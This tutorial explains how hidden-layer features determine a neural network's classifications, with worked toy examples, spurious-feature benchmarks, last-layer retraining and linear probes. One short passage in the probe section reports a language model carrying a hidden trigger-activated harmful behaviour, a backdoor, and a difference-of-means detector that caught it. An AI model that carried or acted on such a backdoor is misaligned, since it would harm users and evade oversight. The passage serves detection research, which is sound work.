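# How hidden features determine a neural network's classifications, and how to show it

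## What it means for a hidden feature to decide a classification

A neural network classifier assigns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, to one of a fixed set of classes. It processes the input through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by learned weights, usually applies a simple nonlinear function (the most common, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero), and passes on the resulting list of numbers. This list is the layer's representation of the input, and each number in it is the activation of one unit, or neuron. The layers between the input and the output are called hidden layers. Training determines what the numbers in these layers represent, without anyone specifying it.

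A feature is a property that a representation encodes. Explaining why a network put a photograph in one class and not another partly means finding which properties of the photograph produced the answer through the numbers in its hidden layers. This is a causal question. A hidden layer usually encodes far more than the later layers use, so listing what it contains is not enough to explain the answer.

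### Two parts and a margin

An investigator can split any classifier into an upstream part, which turns the input into a vector h, and a downstream part, which turns h into the output. Harding (2023) sets the problem up this way in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*. The investigator chooses where to split the classifier.

The simplest place is just before the final step. There the downstream part is one weighted sum per class: each class has a weight vector w and a constant b, and its score, or logit, is w · h + b. The class with the highest logit is the answer. Between two rival classes only the difference counts, and this difference is the margin:

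margin = logit(A) − logit(B) = (w_A − w_B) · h + (b_A − b_B)

The network favours A when the margin is positive and B when it is negative. The same margin can be used for language models. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) study how a model continues "The parents". They take the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is", which reduces a prediction over the whole vocabulary to a choice between two classes.

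A toy network sorts photographs into waterbirds and landbirds, and its last hidden layer has three units. The first tracks wing shape (positive for wings typical of waterbirds), the second the background (positive for water) and the third eye colour (positive for pale eyes). Each averages zero over the dataset. Most waterbirds in the training photographs happened to be over water, so the background predicted the label well without defining the class, which makes it a spurious feature. Training gave it the largest weight. The waterbird weights minus the landbird weights are (1, 2, 0), and the constants cancel. One photograph shows a landbird standing in front of a lake, and its hidden activations are h = (−1.5, 1.2, 0.8).

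| Feature | Value in h | Weight | Contribution to margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wing shape | −1.5 | 1 | −1.5 |
| Water background | 1.2 | 2 | 2.4 |
| Eye colour | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |

The margin is 0.9, so the network labels this landbird a waterbird. Setting the background to its average of 0, with the other two values unchanged, lowers the margin to −1.5 and changes the label to "landbird", which is correct, so the water decided this classification. Eye colour, the third value, had no part in it, since changing that value to −50 would leave the margin at 0.9.

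A feature can contribute to a classification without deciding it. If a real waterbird appears in front of the same lake, with a wing value of 1.5, the margin is 3.9. Without the background, the margin is 1.5, and the network still classifies the bird as a waterbird. The background adds 2.4 in both photographs, but only the first classification depends on it. So anyone claiming that a feature decided a classification has to specify the input, the rival class, and the value that would replace the feature's actual value.

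Transformers, the architecture behind current language models and many image classifiers, need a little more care. A transformer splits its input into tokens (pieces of words, or patches of an image) and keeps one vector for each. Every layer adds to that vector. In the notation of Arora and colleagues, the vector at one position after layer i is

r(i) = r(i−1) + a(i) + m(i)

where a(i) is the output of the attention block, which brings in information from other positions, and m(i) is the output of the MLP block, a small network that works on each position separately. This running sum is the residual stream. A classifier needs one vector to read from, and there are two common choices. BERT, a language model from 2018, places a special classification token (CLS) at the front of the input, and a classifier built on BERT typically takes the final-layer vector above that token and nothing else.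 A model that generates text uses the vector at the last position, from which it computes the logits of the next token. In either case that vector is h. At earlier layers, though, one position no longer holds everything that matters, since later attention blocks can still fetch information from the others.

### Features, directions and units

The bird classifier gives every feature its own unit. Parts of some real networks come close to this. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of curve-detecting units in the early layers of an image classifier, but reports that units matching a single feature seem rare in large language models. Many units in those models are polysemantic, which means that they respond to several unrelated features.

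It is therefore safer to think of a feature as lying along a direction. A direction is a vector of length one in the space of activations, and an input's value along it is the dot product of the representation with that vector. A single unit is the special case in which the direction has a 1 in one place and zeros elsewhere. Elhage and colleagues call a representation linear when it is a sum of directions, each scaled by the value of its feature:

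h = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + fₙvₙ

Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) argue in *Why Linear Interpretability Works* that features lie along directions because of the transformer's architecture. A transformer's logits are a linear function of its last hidden state, so any feature that this final step picks up must occupy the same subspace in every context. To test this, they trained a small transformer on division modulo 97 and replaced the linear final step with a small nonlinear network. The model reached about 95% accuracy, but in runs where it had found an irregular solution, a linear probe (a small model trained to predict the answer from the hidden states) reached only about 20%. The experiment supports the argument but also shows its limits. Features can take other shapes when the step that reads them is nonlinear, and much of the computation between a middle layer and the output is nonlinear.

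Feature directions can fail to line up with individual units simply because the axes are rotated. If we rotate the first two axes of the bird classifier by 45 degrees, and the weights with them, the first unit holds (wing + background)/√2 = −0.21 and the second holds (background − wing)/√2 = 1.91, with weights of 2.12 and 0.71. The margin is still 0.9 and every photograph gets the same answer as before, but both units now respond to both features. Setting the second unit to zero moves the margin to −0.45 and flips the answer, but does not show whether the wings or the water was responsible. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that a rotation can produce polysemantic neurons while the feature directions stay at right angles.

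The more interesting reason is superposition, in which a layer may represent more features than it has dimensions. A space of m dimensions has room for only m directions at right angles to each other, but for many more that are nearly at right angles. If two directions overlap, the presence of one feature produces a small false reading of the other, which is called interference. Interference does little harm when features are sparse (absent from most inputs), because overlapping features then seldom occur together and a nonlinearity can remove small false readings. For example, if five directions are spread evenly around a circle, neighbours are 72 degrees apart, so a feature with value 1 produces a reading of 0.31 along each neighbour. Subtracting 0.31 and applying ReLU removes the false readings but shrinks the true one to 0.69.

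Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to compress five features of unequal importance into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were dense, the network represented the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest, but when they were sparse, it represented more of them along overlapping directions. How many features a layer can usefully hold depends on how they are recovered. According to Shi and colleagues, a single linear map that recovers every combination of active features needs a layer width nearly quadratic in the number of active features, whereas sparse optimisation can work with a width that grows about linearly. These results come from toy and theoretical models, and Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear what carries over to real networks.

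If features do outnumber units and lie in unknown directions, someone has to find the directions. The usual tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that learns to rewrite the first network's activations as a short sum drawn from a long dictionary:

h ≈ b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_M d_M, with z = σ(Wh + c)

The vectors d are the dictionary's directions, and M is much larger than the dimension of h. The function σ leaves only a few of the coefficients z nonzero. Training adjusts W, c, b and the directions to make the squared difference between h and its reconstruction small, as in *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026). The dictionary in *A survey detection channel overrides the pixels in an astronomical foundation model* (2026) has 8,192 directions, of which 32 are active at a time, and leaves 3.2% of the variance in the activations unexplained. But good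 reconstruction did not predict which dictionaries would supply directions that steer the model.

An SAE feature is thus one candidate among others. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* that SAEs do not decompose a model's activity in a unique way, and advise treating the choice of neuron, direction or larger structure as a hypothesis to test. Plain neurons can do well in such a test. Arora and colleagues studied the choice between singular and plural verbs in Llama 3.1 8B and found that about 200 neurons inside the MLP blocks accounted for nearly the whole logit difference when they set the other MLP neurons to their averages. This set of neurons was as compact as the SAE features they compared.

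### Present, decodable, used

The statement "this layer contains the background" can mean that information about the background is present, that it is decodable, or that the network uses it. Su and Zhang (2026) define each claim in *Encoding, Decodability, and Use*. Information about a property is present in h if the mutual information between the property and h exceeds zero, where mutual information is the average reduction in uncertainty about one variable from learning the other. The property is decodable if some model from a stated family can predict it from h within a stated error, so a property that one family cannot decode may still be decodable by another. The classifier uses the property if intervening on it changes the distribution of outputs.

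Su and Zhang define use by intervening on the property itself, for example with a simulator that renders the same scene with a different motion. This shows whether the property matters to the classifier, but not where in the network it matters. To show that the classifier uses a hidden feature, one has to intervene inside the network by changing h, running the remaining layers as usual, and checking whether the output changes as expected from the information in h.

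Presence proves the least of the three, and a theorem explains why. Let Y be the true label, X the image and H a hidden representation. The network computes H from X and has no other access to Y, so the data processing inequality applies:

I(Y; H) ≤ I(Y; X)

No layer holds more information about the label than the image does. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, illustrate this with a classifier that detects lions. The answer to "Lion or no lion?" contains at most one bit of information, and any part of it that a layer holds was already in the pixels. A layer that never maps two different inputs to the same vector keeps all of the information, as *Conditional probing* (2021) notes. A layer with random, untrained weights can do this. Since the raw pixels hold at least as much information about the label as any layer, measuring that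 information can't show what the network has computed.

What the layers change is how easy the information is to get at. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, use the case of an encrypted message. In Shannon's sense it is as informative about the sender's plans as the plain text, since unlimited computation could decrypt it, but a reader with limited means gets almost nothing from it. They define usable information relative to a family V of predictors, as the improvement in the best member's predictions when it sees X:

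I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

Here H_V is the lowest average loss that any predictor in V can achieve, without X in the first term and with it in the second. Processing X can increase the difference between the two terms, as decryption does. A good image classifier also increases it. Alain and Bengio observed that linear models predict the class better from deeper layers, even though those layers can only have lost information. In a biological parallel, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, describe the retina's output as carrying the identity of objects in a form that a linear model cannot extract.

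Decoding a feature from a hidden state shows that the feature is stored in a format the probe can read, but not that the network uses it. Su and Zhang prove this with a two-number representation, h = (M, Z), where M and Z are independent and the classifier outputs the sign of Z. A probe that returns the first number recovers M perfectly, yet changing M never alters the output. Eye colour in the bird classifier is the same construction with a third unit added. Something similar seems to happen in trained networks, where later layers need not erase information they don't use. Baker and colleagues cite image networks that were trained only to name objects, yet a linear model can read an object's pose from their middle layers. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports the reverse in a vision transformer that counts objects, where some hidden states drive the answer although probes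 recover little from them.

The inequality also applies after h. Each step from the last hidden state to the logits, and from the logits to the chosen class, can lose information about the correct label but cannot add any. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) uses this to explain how a probe can be right where the model is wrong, and cautions that the comparison alone does not identify a causal route. For example, a probe that read only the wing value of −1.5 in h would classify the lakeside landbird correctly. The network also used the wing value, but it gave more weight to the lake.

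Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that probing studies between 2016 and 2019 found a wide range of information in models' activations. They warn that researchers must still think carefully about what they can conclude from the presence of this information.

### What it takes to represent a property

Machine learning researchers use "representation" loosely for any vector of activations. Philosophers of cognitive science set stricter requirements, which Harding turns into three criteria that experiments can check. The activations must carry information about a property, the system must use that information to perform its task, and it must be possible, at least in principle, for an activation vector to misrepresent the property. Harding offers these criteria as building blocks for a theory of representation, but does not claim that they are jointly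 necessary and sufficient.

A successful probe shows that the hidden representation h carries information about a property Z. The amount of information is I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h). A probe's expected cross-entropy loss on the task's inputs is never lower than H(Z | h), so h carries at least H(Z) minus that loss. For example, a yes-or-no property that is true of half the inputs has an entropy of 1 bit. If a probe predicts it with an expected loss of 0.2 bits, h carries at least 0.8 bits about it.

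Showing that a system uses the information h carries about Z requires an intervention. The system uses that information if its output gets worse when the information is reduced and h is otherwise unchanged. Harding finds a difficulty with each part of this test. First, nobody knows in what form the downstream part of the system extracts the information, so Harding proposes reducing it for every successful probe that could plausibly stand in for the downstream part, with a preference for linear and small probes. Second, the same activations carry other properties, which an edit can easily disturb. Neither problem arises in the original bird classifier, where each feature has its own unit and the weights are visible. The second problem does arise in the rotated version.

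The third criterion is needed because an explanation of a network has to cover its mistakes, and information alone doesn't determine what counts as a mistake. Baker and colleagues give the example of a person wearing prism glasses that flip the visual image. This person reaches left for an object on the right, yet their visual states carry exactly as much information about where things are as anyone else's. Their visual state is wrong only relative to how the rest of the system uses it.

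In the bird example, this separates two errors that produce the same wrong label. Suppose a landbird perches in front of a blue wall and the second unit again has the value 1.2. The final step then treats the picture as if it contained water, which it doesn't, and the network classifies the bird as a waterbird. This is misrepresentation, and the fault lies in how the early layers compute the background. In the lakeside photograph, all three hidden values are correct. The fault there is the weight of 2 on a property that does not make a bird a waterbird, and improving how the early layers compute the background would not remove it.

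## Tracing a decision back to the last hidden layer

At the last hidden layer, an investigator can divide a decision into parts without any approximation. Only a weighted sum lies between this layer and the logits, so the margin between classes A and B is a constant plus one term per unit:

margin = Δb + Δw₁h₁ + Δw₂h₂ + … + Δw_m h_m

Here Δw is w_A − w_B, Δb is b_A − b_B, and m is the number of units. Each unit's term is its share of the margin. In the lakeside photograph, the shares were −1.5 for the wings, 2.4 for the water and 0 for eye colour. Units in earlier layers affect the output through further nonlinear steps, so dividing the margin among them requires more assumptions.

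The same calculation works for directions. If h is a sum of feature directions vᵢ scaled by values fᵢ, each feature's share is fᵢ(Δw · vᵢ). An SAE's dictionary supplies such a sum but leaves a reconstruction error e, whose share is Δw · e. Even a small error can have a large share. In the lakeside photograph, an error of length 0.4 would make up less than 4% of the squared length of h, but if it pointed along Δw, it would account for 0.89 of the margin of 0.9.

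The shares have to be calculated from the margin, because a single logit can be misleading. Adding the same vector to every class's weights shifts all the logits equally and leaves the probabilities unchanged. If the weight on eye colour rose by 5 for both bird classes, the pale eyes in the lakeside photograph would add 4 to the waterbird logit and look like strong evidence. But they would also add 4 to the landbird logit, so the margin would not change.

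Each unit's share of the margin also depends on the zero point from which its activation is measured. ReLU activations are never negative, and a unit might have a value near 3 for every image. With a weight difference of 2, it would add about 6 to every margin, which doesn't help explain why two photographs got different labels. Subtracting each unit's average activation over the dataset removes this constant part. The shares then add up to the difference between the image's margin and the average margin.

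The sum does not show what a unit's value means. The toy classifier came with a description of its three units, but the last hidden layer of ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, has 2,048 units and no descriptions. The sum also does not show how the earlier layers computed a value, since a background value of 1.2 has the same share whether it came from a lake or a blue wall.

### Neural collapse

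The shares are informative only if h differs between images in ways that reflect how the network classified them. Long training can shrink these differences. Developers often keep training a classifier after it labels every training image correctly, because the loss can still fall. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, measured the last hidden layer during this phase in three families of image classifiers on seven datasets. They found four changes, which together they call neural collapse:

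- The representations of each class gather at the class mean.
- The class means end up at equal distances from the overall mean and at equal angles to each other. With C classes, the cosine of each angle approaches −1/(C − 1), the widest equal spacing possible.
- Each class's weight vector comes to point in the direction of its class mean, measured from the overall mean.
- The network's answer becomes the class whose mean is nearest to h.

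Suppose that collapse is complete, that every class mean lies at distance r from the overall mean, and that each weight vector is α times the class mean's offset from the overall mean. If the constants cancel, an image of class A has this margin over any rival:

margin = α(r² + r²/(C − 1)) = αr² · C/(C − 1)

With ten classes, the margin is 1.11αr² for every image and every rival class. The sum over units is still exact, but each unit's share is the same for every image in the class. In a collapsed bird classifier, a landbird in a forest and a landbird beside a lake would have the same h. The last layer would not show whether the wings or the background had led to the answer, so an investigator would have to look in an earlier layer.

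People usually want explanations for images that are new to the network, and collapse seldom goes this far on those. In *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022) confirmed that training images often collapse but found that test images do not. They also explain that full collapse on test images is implausible, because if every new image landed on the mean of its correct class, a network trained on ten images would already contain a perfect classifier.

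Even the representations of training images keep some structure within each class. In *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023) merged the ten classes of the image dataset CIFAR-10 into five and trained a network on the merged labels until it converged. The representations appeared to have collapsed, but clustering them recovered the original ten classes. The remaining variation is so small, however, that it can contribute little to the margin.

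Theory also supports collapse. According to *Neural Collapse is Globally Optimal in Deep Regularized ResNets and Transformers* (2025), it is the best solution available to these networks when training includes regularisation (a penalty on large weights). But ordinary training runs may stop well short of that optimum. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025), Hill, LaBonte and colleagues looked for collapse on four standard benchmarks for spurious features. They found no strong evidence of it within the usual number of training steps, and the spread within classes still had not vanished after more than three times that number.

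### Birds, backgrounds and dominoes

One of those four benchmarks, Waterbirds, is the real counterpart of the toy bird classifier. It consists of photographs of birds pasted onto photographs of land or water. The label is the type of bird, and bird type and background together define four groups. The background matches the bird type in 95% of the training images. The two matching groups have 3,498 and 1,057 images, and the two conflicting groups have 184 and 56. Worst-group accuracy is the classifier's lowest accuracy on any of the four groups.

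In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) used such data to test whether a network that relies on backgrounds has also learned about birds. They took a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and trained it further on several versions of Waterbirds. They tested each network on ordinary images and on the same birds against a plain grey background. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

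| Training images | Ordinary test images | Background removed |
|---|---|---|
| Background matches bird in 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Background matches bird in 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background matches bird in 100% | 38.4% | 94% |
| Birds on grey only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

When the background matched the bird in every training image, the network misclassified most images in its worst group. With the background removed, it recognised the same birds almost as well as any other network did. Its final weights were the same in both tests. The last hidden layer contained the bird features, and their weights had the correct sign, but the background outweighed them when it conflicted with the bird.

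The bottom row shows that the ordinary test alone can mislead. The network trained on grey images couldn't learn from them that water goes with waterbirds, but it did about as badly on ordinary images as the network trained at 95%. Unfamiliar scenery can evidently lower accuracy as much as a learned shortcut. The bird can also be the spurious feature, as it was when Kirichenko and colleagues reversed the task and trained networks to name the background. With a 95% match, worst-group accuracy was 77.4% on ordinary images and 93.1% on backgrounds without birds.

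They also compared logits across three versions of each image: the whole picture, the bird alone and the background alone. The logit for the whole picture was close to the sum of the other two. The last layer's exact sum over units does not guarantee this, because earlier layers could have mixed bird and background within each unit. A unit might, for example, respond only to a duck on water. The near-additivity suggests that the network processed the bird and background almost independently and combined them at the end, as the toy classifier does. Waterbirds may favour this result because its birds and backgrounds come from separate photographs.

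A harder test uses the Dominoes dataset, in which each image has two halves. The top half shows a handwritten 0 or 1. These digits are easy to tell apart and serve as the spurious feature. The bottom half determines the label and shows a 7 or 9, a coat or dress, or a car or truck, depending on the version. Kirichenko and colleagues trained small networks from scratch on data in which the top digit matched the label in 95%, 99% or 100% of the images. At 100%, the networks relied on the top half alone, and worst-group accuracy was 0%.

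Blacking out the top half is an unreliable test of what such a network has learned about the bottom half, because the network may treat the black area as a 1, which has fewer white pixels than a 0. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore froze the network and trained a logistic regression (a linear classifier) to predict the label from its final features, using images in which all four groups were equally common. At 95% and 99%, this classifier was nearly as accurate as a network trained on the bottom halves alone. At 100%, it still did well on the digits and the clothes, but not on the cars and trucks.

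A control experiment weakens the result at 100%. Networks trained only on the top halves had no coats or trucks in their training data, but a new final layer on their features reached 92.5% accuracy on the digits, 92.1% on the clothes and 61.4% on the vehicles. The networks trained on whole images at 100% were clearly better only on the digits, where the probe's accuracy was 99%. For clothes and vehicles, the probe's accuracy may have been a by-product of the networks learning to tell 0 from 1. For networks trained at 95% and 99%, the probe beat the control on all three versions, so those networks had learned about the bottom half.

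### Retraining only the last layer

If the last hidden layer contains the right feature and the final weights give it too little influence, new weights should be enough to correct the decisions. Kirichenko and colleagues call this method Deep Feature Reweighting. It goes as follows:

1. Train the whole network in the ordinary way, spurious features included.
2. Discard the final layer and freeze everything before it.
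3. Collect a small set of images in which every group is equally common, preferably images that the network has not seen.
4. Fit a logistic regression from h to the label on this set, with a penalty that pushes unhelpful weights to zero.
5. Repeat the fit on ten random balanced subsets, average the weights, and use the result as the new final layer.

In the balanced set, the background no longer predicts the label, so the regression has little reason to give it weight. Suppose that retraining changes the toy classifier's weights from (1, 2, 0) to (2, 0.2, 0). The lakeside landbird still has h = (−1.5, 1.2, 0.8), and its new margin is

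2 × (−1.5) + 0.2 × 1.2 + 0 × 0.8 = −2.76

The label changes from "waterbird" to "landbird" although no hidden value has changed. The landbird in front of the blue wall has the same wing and background values, so its label becomes correct too. The network still represents water that isn't there, but the mistake now adds only 0.24 to the margin.

On the real benchmarks, the method helped most with the groups where the classifier had been weakest. The other three benchmarks are CelebA (is this person's hair blond?), MultiNLI (does one sentence contradict another, follow from it, or neither?) and CivilComments (is this comment toxic?). The last two use the language model BERT. Blond men make up 1% of the CelebA images.

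| Dataset | Spurious feature | Worst group, before | Worst group, after | Mean, before | Mean, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Background | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| CelebA | Gender | 46.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| MultiNLI | Negation words | 65.9% | 74.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| CivilComments | Mentions of identity groups | 55.6% | 70.1% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

The mean accuracy weights each group by its share of the training data, where the spurious feature usually predicts the correct class, so giving up that feature lowers the mean. On Waterbirds, the method slightly outperformed Group DRO (91.4%), which trains the whole network to do well on its worst group and needs group labels for all the training images.

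In *Inference Dynamics* (2026), Wang and Lu repeated the 2022 Waterbirds comparison with a ResNet-50 and a newer architecture, the vision transformer, and the effect held. Averaged over both models, worst-group accuracy rose from 75.8% after standard training to 89.8% after last-layer retraining. On UrbanCars, a dataset with two spurious features, worst-group accuracy rose from 47.7% to only 66.2%. Wang and Lu also measured how much predictions still differed from those for matched images without the spurious cue. On Waterbirds, retraining reduced this difference from 0.89 to 0.61. Much of the background's influence therefore remained, which is one reason to consider editing earlier layers.

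Retraining seems to work for the reason the toy example suggests. In *Complexity Matters*, Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) trained small networks on artificial data and could see which inputs each neuron relied on. One group of neurons relied on the core feature (the property that defines the class) and another on the spurious feature. Retraining the last layer reduced the weights on the spurious group relative to those on the core group. In image classifiers, where neurons are harder to sort, the researchers fitted one final layer to predict the core feature and another to predict the spurious one, and found that few neurons had large weights in both.

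Balanced data matter more than retraining itself. Hill and colleagues varied the ratio of small to large groups in both the original and retraining sets, and found that retraining clearly helped only when the retraining set was better balanced than the original, although some earlier studies had reported gains even when the two were equally unbalanced. Their finding is consistent with how the last layer sums weighted features, since a regression fitted to images in which water still predicts waterbirds is likely to give water a large weight again.

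### When the core feature is missing

New final weights can only use what h contains. This limited what Kirichenko and colleagues could achieve when they retrained the last layer of an ImageNet classifier to rely more on shape. On images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, the original network classified by shape 21.4% of the time. Retraining its last layer on images without their natural textures raised this to 34.0%, while training a whole network on such images gave 81.4%.

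Much of the success on Waterbirds depends on what the network learned beforehand. Waterbirds has fewer than 5,000 training images, and a network trained on them from random weights had a worst-group accuracy of 6.9%. Retraining its last layer raised that to only 53.9%, while a new last layer on a network trained only on ImageNet reached 88.7%. So ImageNet probably supplied most of the knowledge of birds behind the 94% in the earlier table, which came from training with perfectly matched backgrounds. That result does not show that such training teaches a network about birds. On CelebA, a far larger dataset, starting from random weights did much less harm, and retraining the last layer still reached 85.0%.

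A strong spurious feature also slows down the learning of the core feature. Qiu and colleagues derive how much for a simplified case. Let λ be the share of examples in which the two features agree, and suppose that the network has so far learned only the spurious one. Its best strategy is to give the label suggested by that feature a probability of λ. Its error is then 1 − λ on the examples where the features agree and λ on the rest, for an average of

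λ(1 − λ) + (1 − λ)λ = 2λ(1 − λ)

A network that has learned nothing has an average error of 1/2. Error drives learning, so once the network has learned the spurious feature, the signal for the core feature is multiplied by 4λ(1 − λ). This factor is 0.19 at λ = 0.95, and the signal vanishes at λ = 1. The network learns a simpler spurious feature sooner, so the core feature has to develop under the weaker signal for longer.

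With unlimited data, the networks in these experiments eventually learned the core feature fully even at λ = 0.99, but with limited data, slower learning led to worse results. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) proves a similar result for a core feature that depends on whether two signs agree. When a simple linear feature also predicts the label, a given sample size is too small for the network to learn the core feature.

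Kirichenko and colleagues trained a small network from scratch to classify digits whose colour predicted their class. The more reliable the colour was, the lower the network's worst-group accuracy after retraining. When colour matched class in 95% of the images, retraining raised this accuracy from 40.8% to 91.6%, close to the 94.5% that the network reached when colour was uninformative. When colour matched class in 99.5% of the images, accuracy rose from 0% to 80.4%, and when it matched in all of them, from 0% to 77.3%.

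Noise can do similar harm even when the core feature is easy to learn. On Waterbirds, the bird always agrees with the label and the background agrees 95% of the time, so the bird is the better predictor. If annotators mislabelled enough birds, the background would become the better one. Ye, Zou and Zhang (2023), in *Freeze then Train*, analyse this in a two-layer linear network with unlimited data. The lowest training loss is reached when the core feature has this share of the weight:

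α = η²_spurious / (η²_core + η²_spurious)

Here η² is the variance of the noise in each feature's relation to the label. If the core feature's noise variance is four times that of the spurious feature, α is 0.2, and the network learns a mixture in which the core feature is weak. Retraining has to scale up the mixture to recover the core feature, which also amplifies the spurious part. When the core noise is smaller than the spurious noise, the error after long training and retraining is at most 1 + η²_core/η²_spurious times the best possible error. This guarantee fails when the core noise is larger.

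Ye and colleagues then tested the prediction on Waterbirds by flipping some of the labels. In every case, they fitted a new last layer on balanced data and measured accuracy on the background where it was lower. With no flipped labels, training the network on Waterbirds first improved this accuracy by 1.8 points over using the ImageNet features unchanged. With 10% of the labels flipped, the same training lowered it by 5.5 points. The training already reduced accuracy when 6% of the labels were flipped, just above the 5% of images in which the background disagrees with the bird.

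## Reading decision information from earlier layers with probes

A probe is a small model that predicts some property from a network's representations. The new last layer fitted to a frozen network in the Waterbirds experiments is an example. Investigators can fit a probe to any layer, so probes can also show how early in a network information about the wings or the background becomes readable. A probe's score measures how well that type of probe can predict the property from that layer.

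### Fitting a probe

The usual procedure has six steps:

1. Choose a layer and a position. In a transformer, the position is a token, such as the CLS token or the last one. In a network like ResNet-50, where each layer holds a grid of values for every channel, a common choice is each channel's average over the grid.
2. Run the frozen network over a labelled dataset once and save the activations. Alain and Bengio processed about 100 images per second when they ran ResNet-50 and 6,000 when they read saved activations from disk.
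3. Choose the target: the true label, the network's own answer, or a feature such as the background.
4. Fit the probe on part of the data.
5. Test it on inputs that played no part in the fit.
6. Repeat for every layer and plot the score against depth.

The most common probes are linear. A logistic probe suits a yes-or-no target and turns a weighted sum of the activations into a probability:

p(y = 1 | h) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

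We fit w and b by minimising the average of −log p(correct answer) plus a penalty λ‖w‖², which keeps the weights small. With more than two classes, the probe has one weight vector per class, like the network's own last layer. The problem is convex, so the fit cannot get stuck in a local minimum.

A ridge probe suits a numerical target, such as the share of a picture that is water. It minimises the squared error plus the same penalty. If the rows of H are the activations and y lists the targets, both with their averages subtracted, the solution is

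w = (HᵀH + λI)⁻¹ Hᵀy

The usual score is R², the share of the target's variance that the probe predicts. It is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a probe that does no better than always predicting the target's average.

A difference-of-means probe needs no optimisation. It subtracts the average representation of the inputs without the property from the average of those with it, and scores a new input along the resulting direction:

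d = mean(h | y = 1) − mean(h | y = 0), score = d · h

Barez and colleagues describe such a detector for a language model in which a trigger sets off a hidden harmful behaviour. The detector's direction came from "yes" and "no" answers to whether the model was doing something dangerous, and none of these examples contained the trigger. It still detected triggered inputs with an AUROC above 99%. AUROC is the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one, so guessing gives 50%.

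The difference of means also picks up any feature correlated with the property. Suppose that in the bird classifier the wing unit is 1 for waterbirds and −1 for landbirds, the background unit is 1 for water and −1 for land, and the two match in 95% of images. The class means are then (1, 0.9, 0) and (−1, −0.9, 0), so d = (2, 1.8, 0), which has almost as much weight on the background unit as on the wing unit. A ridge probe with a small penalty would put nearly all its weight on the wing unit, which predicts the label perfectly. As the penalty grows, the probe's direction moves towards the difference of means.

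Results on held-out data can still be misleading. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) used probes to detect whether a language model's context contained an inserted error. Because the wrong values could differ from the right ones in their digits, units or length, the probes could have relied on those differences, so the researchers also tested them on types of error left out of the fit. Choosing the layer with the best score requires another test on new inputs, since the highest of many noisy scores tends to be too high.

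### Layer curves

Alain and Bengio introduced probes on the intermediate layers of image classifiers in 2016. Two groups working on language introduced probes independently in the same year, according to Hewitt and Liang's *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). Alain and Bengio fitted probes for the 1,000 ImageNet classes after each of the 16 blocks of a trained ResNet-50 and measured the probes' error rates on validation images.

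| Part of the network | Channels | Probe error, first to last block |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 3 | 99% |
| Blocks 1–3 | 256 | 94% to 88% |
| Blocks 4–7 | 512 | 87% to 76% |
| Blocks 8–13 | 1,024 | 77% to 51% |
| Blocks 14–16 | 2,048 | 41% to 31% |

The probes' error fell at almost every step through the network, although training directly pushes only the last layer to make the classes linearly separable. Part of the fall may come from averaging over the grid, which left one number per channel and so gave the later probes more inputs, since later layers generally have more channels. But the error also fell across blocks with the same number of channels, most clearly in blocks 8 to 13.

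Layer curves can also show a fault that the training loss does not show. Alain and Bengio built a 128-layer network with a connection that skipped its first half. The network learned its task, but the probes showed that no useful signal passed through the skipped layers, even though their weights were not zero.

Probe accuracy peaks at the end of some networks and earlier in others. In *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025), probe accuracy on 300 classes peaked only at the end of ResNet-152, an image classifier. In *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?* (2026), the accuracy of probes on a vision-language model rose up to layer 20 and fell over the last eight layers. A plausible reason is that the late layers of such a model help predict the next token, which may not require the probed property in the same form.

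### The true label or the network's answer

Alain and Bengio trained their probes to predict the true labels. To explain a decision, an investigator may want to train probes to predict the network's own answer instead. These two targets differ only on inputs the network misclassifies.

Suppose a network classifies 1,000 images and gets 100 of them wrong. A probe that always predicts the true label agrees with the network on the 900 correct images, or 90% of the time, without having learned anything about why the network makes mistakes. A second probe agrees with the network on the same 900 images and on 30 of the errors. If there are only two classes, it gave the true label on the other 70 errors, so it also mostly follows the true label, even though its 93% agreement could suggest that it reads the network's decision well.

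Agreement on the network's errors therefore needs to be reported separately. With 100 errors, an agreement rate of 30% has a standard error of nearly 5 percentage points, so a precise estimate may require more images or harder ones. Having few errors also affects how the probe is trained. If the network's answer matches the true label on 90% of the training examples, a probe trained on the network's answers can learn the true label instead and lose little accuracy. Giving the errors more weight in training reduces this problem.

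A linear probe that agrees perfectly with the network at the last hidden layer shows nothing new, because the network's own final weights are already such a probe. Probes on earlier layers are more informative. If one can predict the network's wrong answers on unseen images, information associated with the mistake is already readable at that layer.

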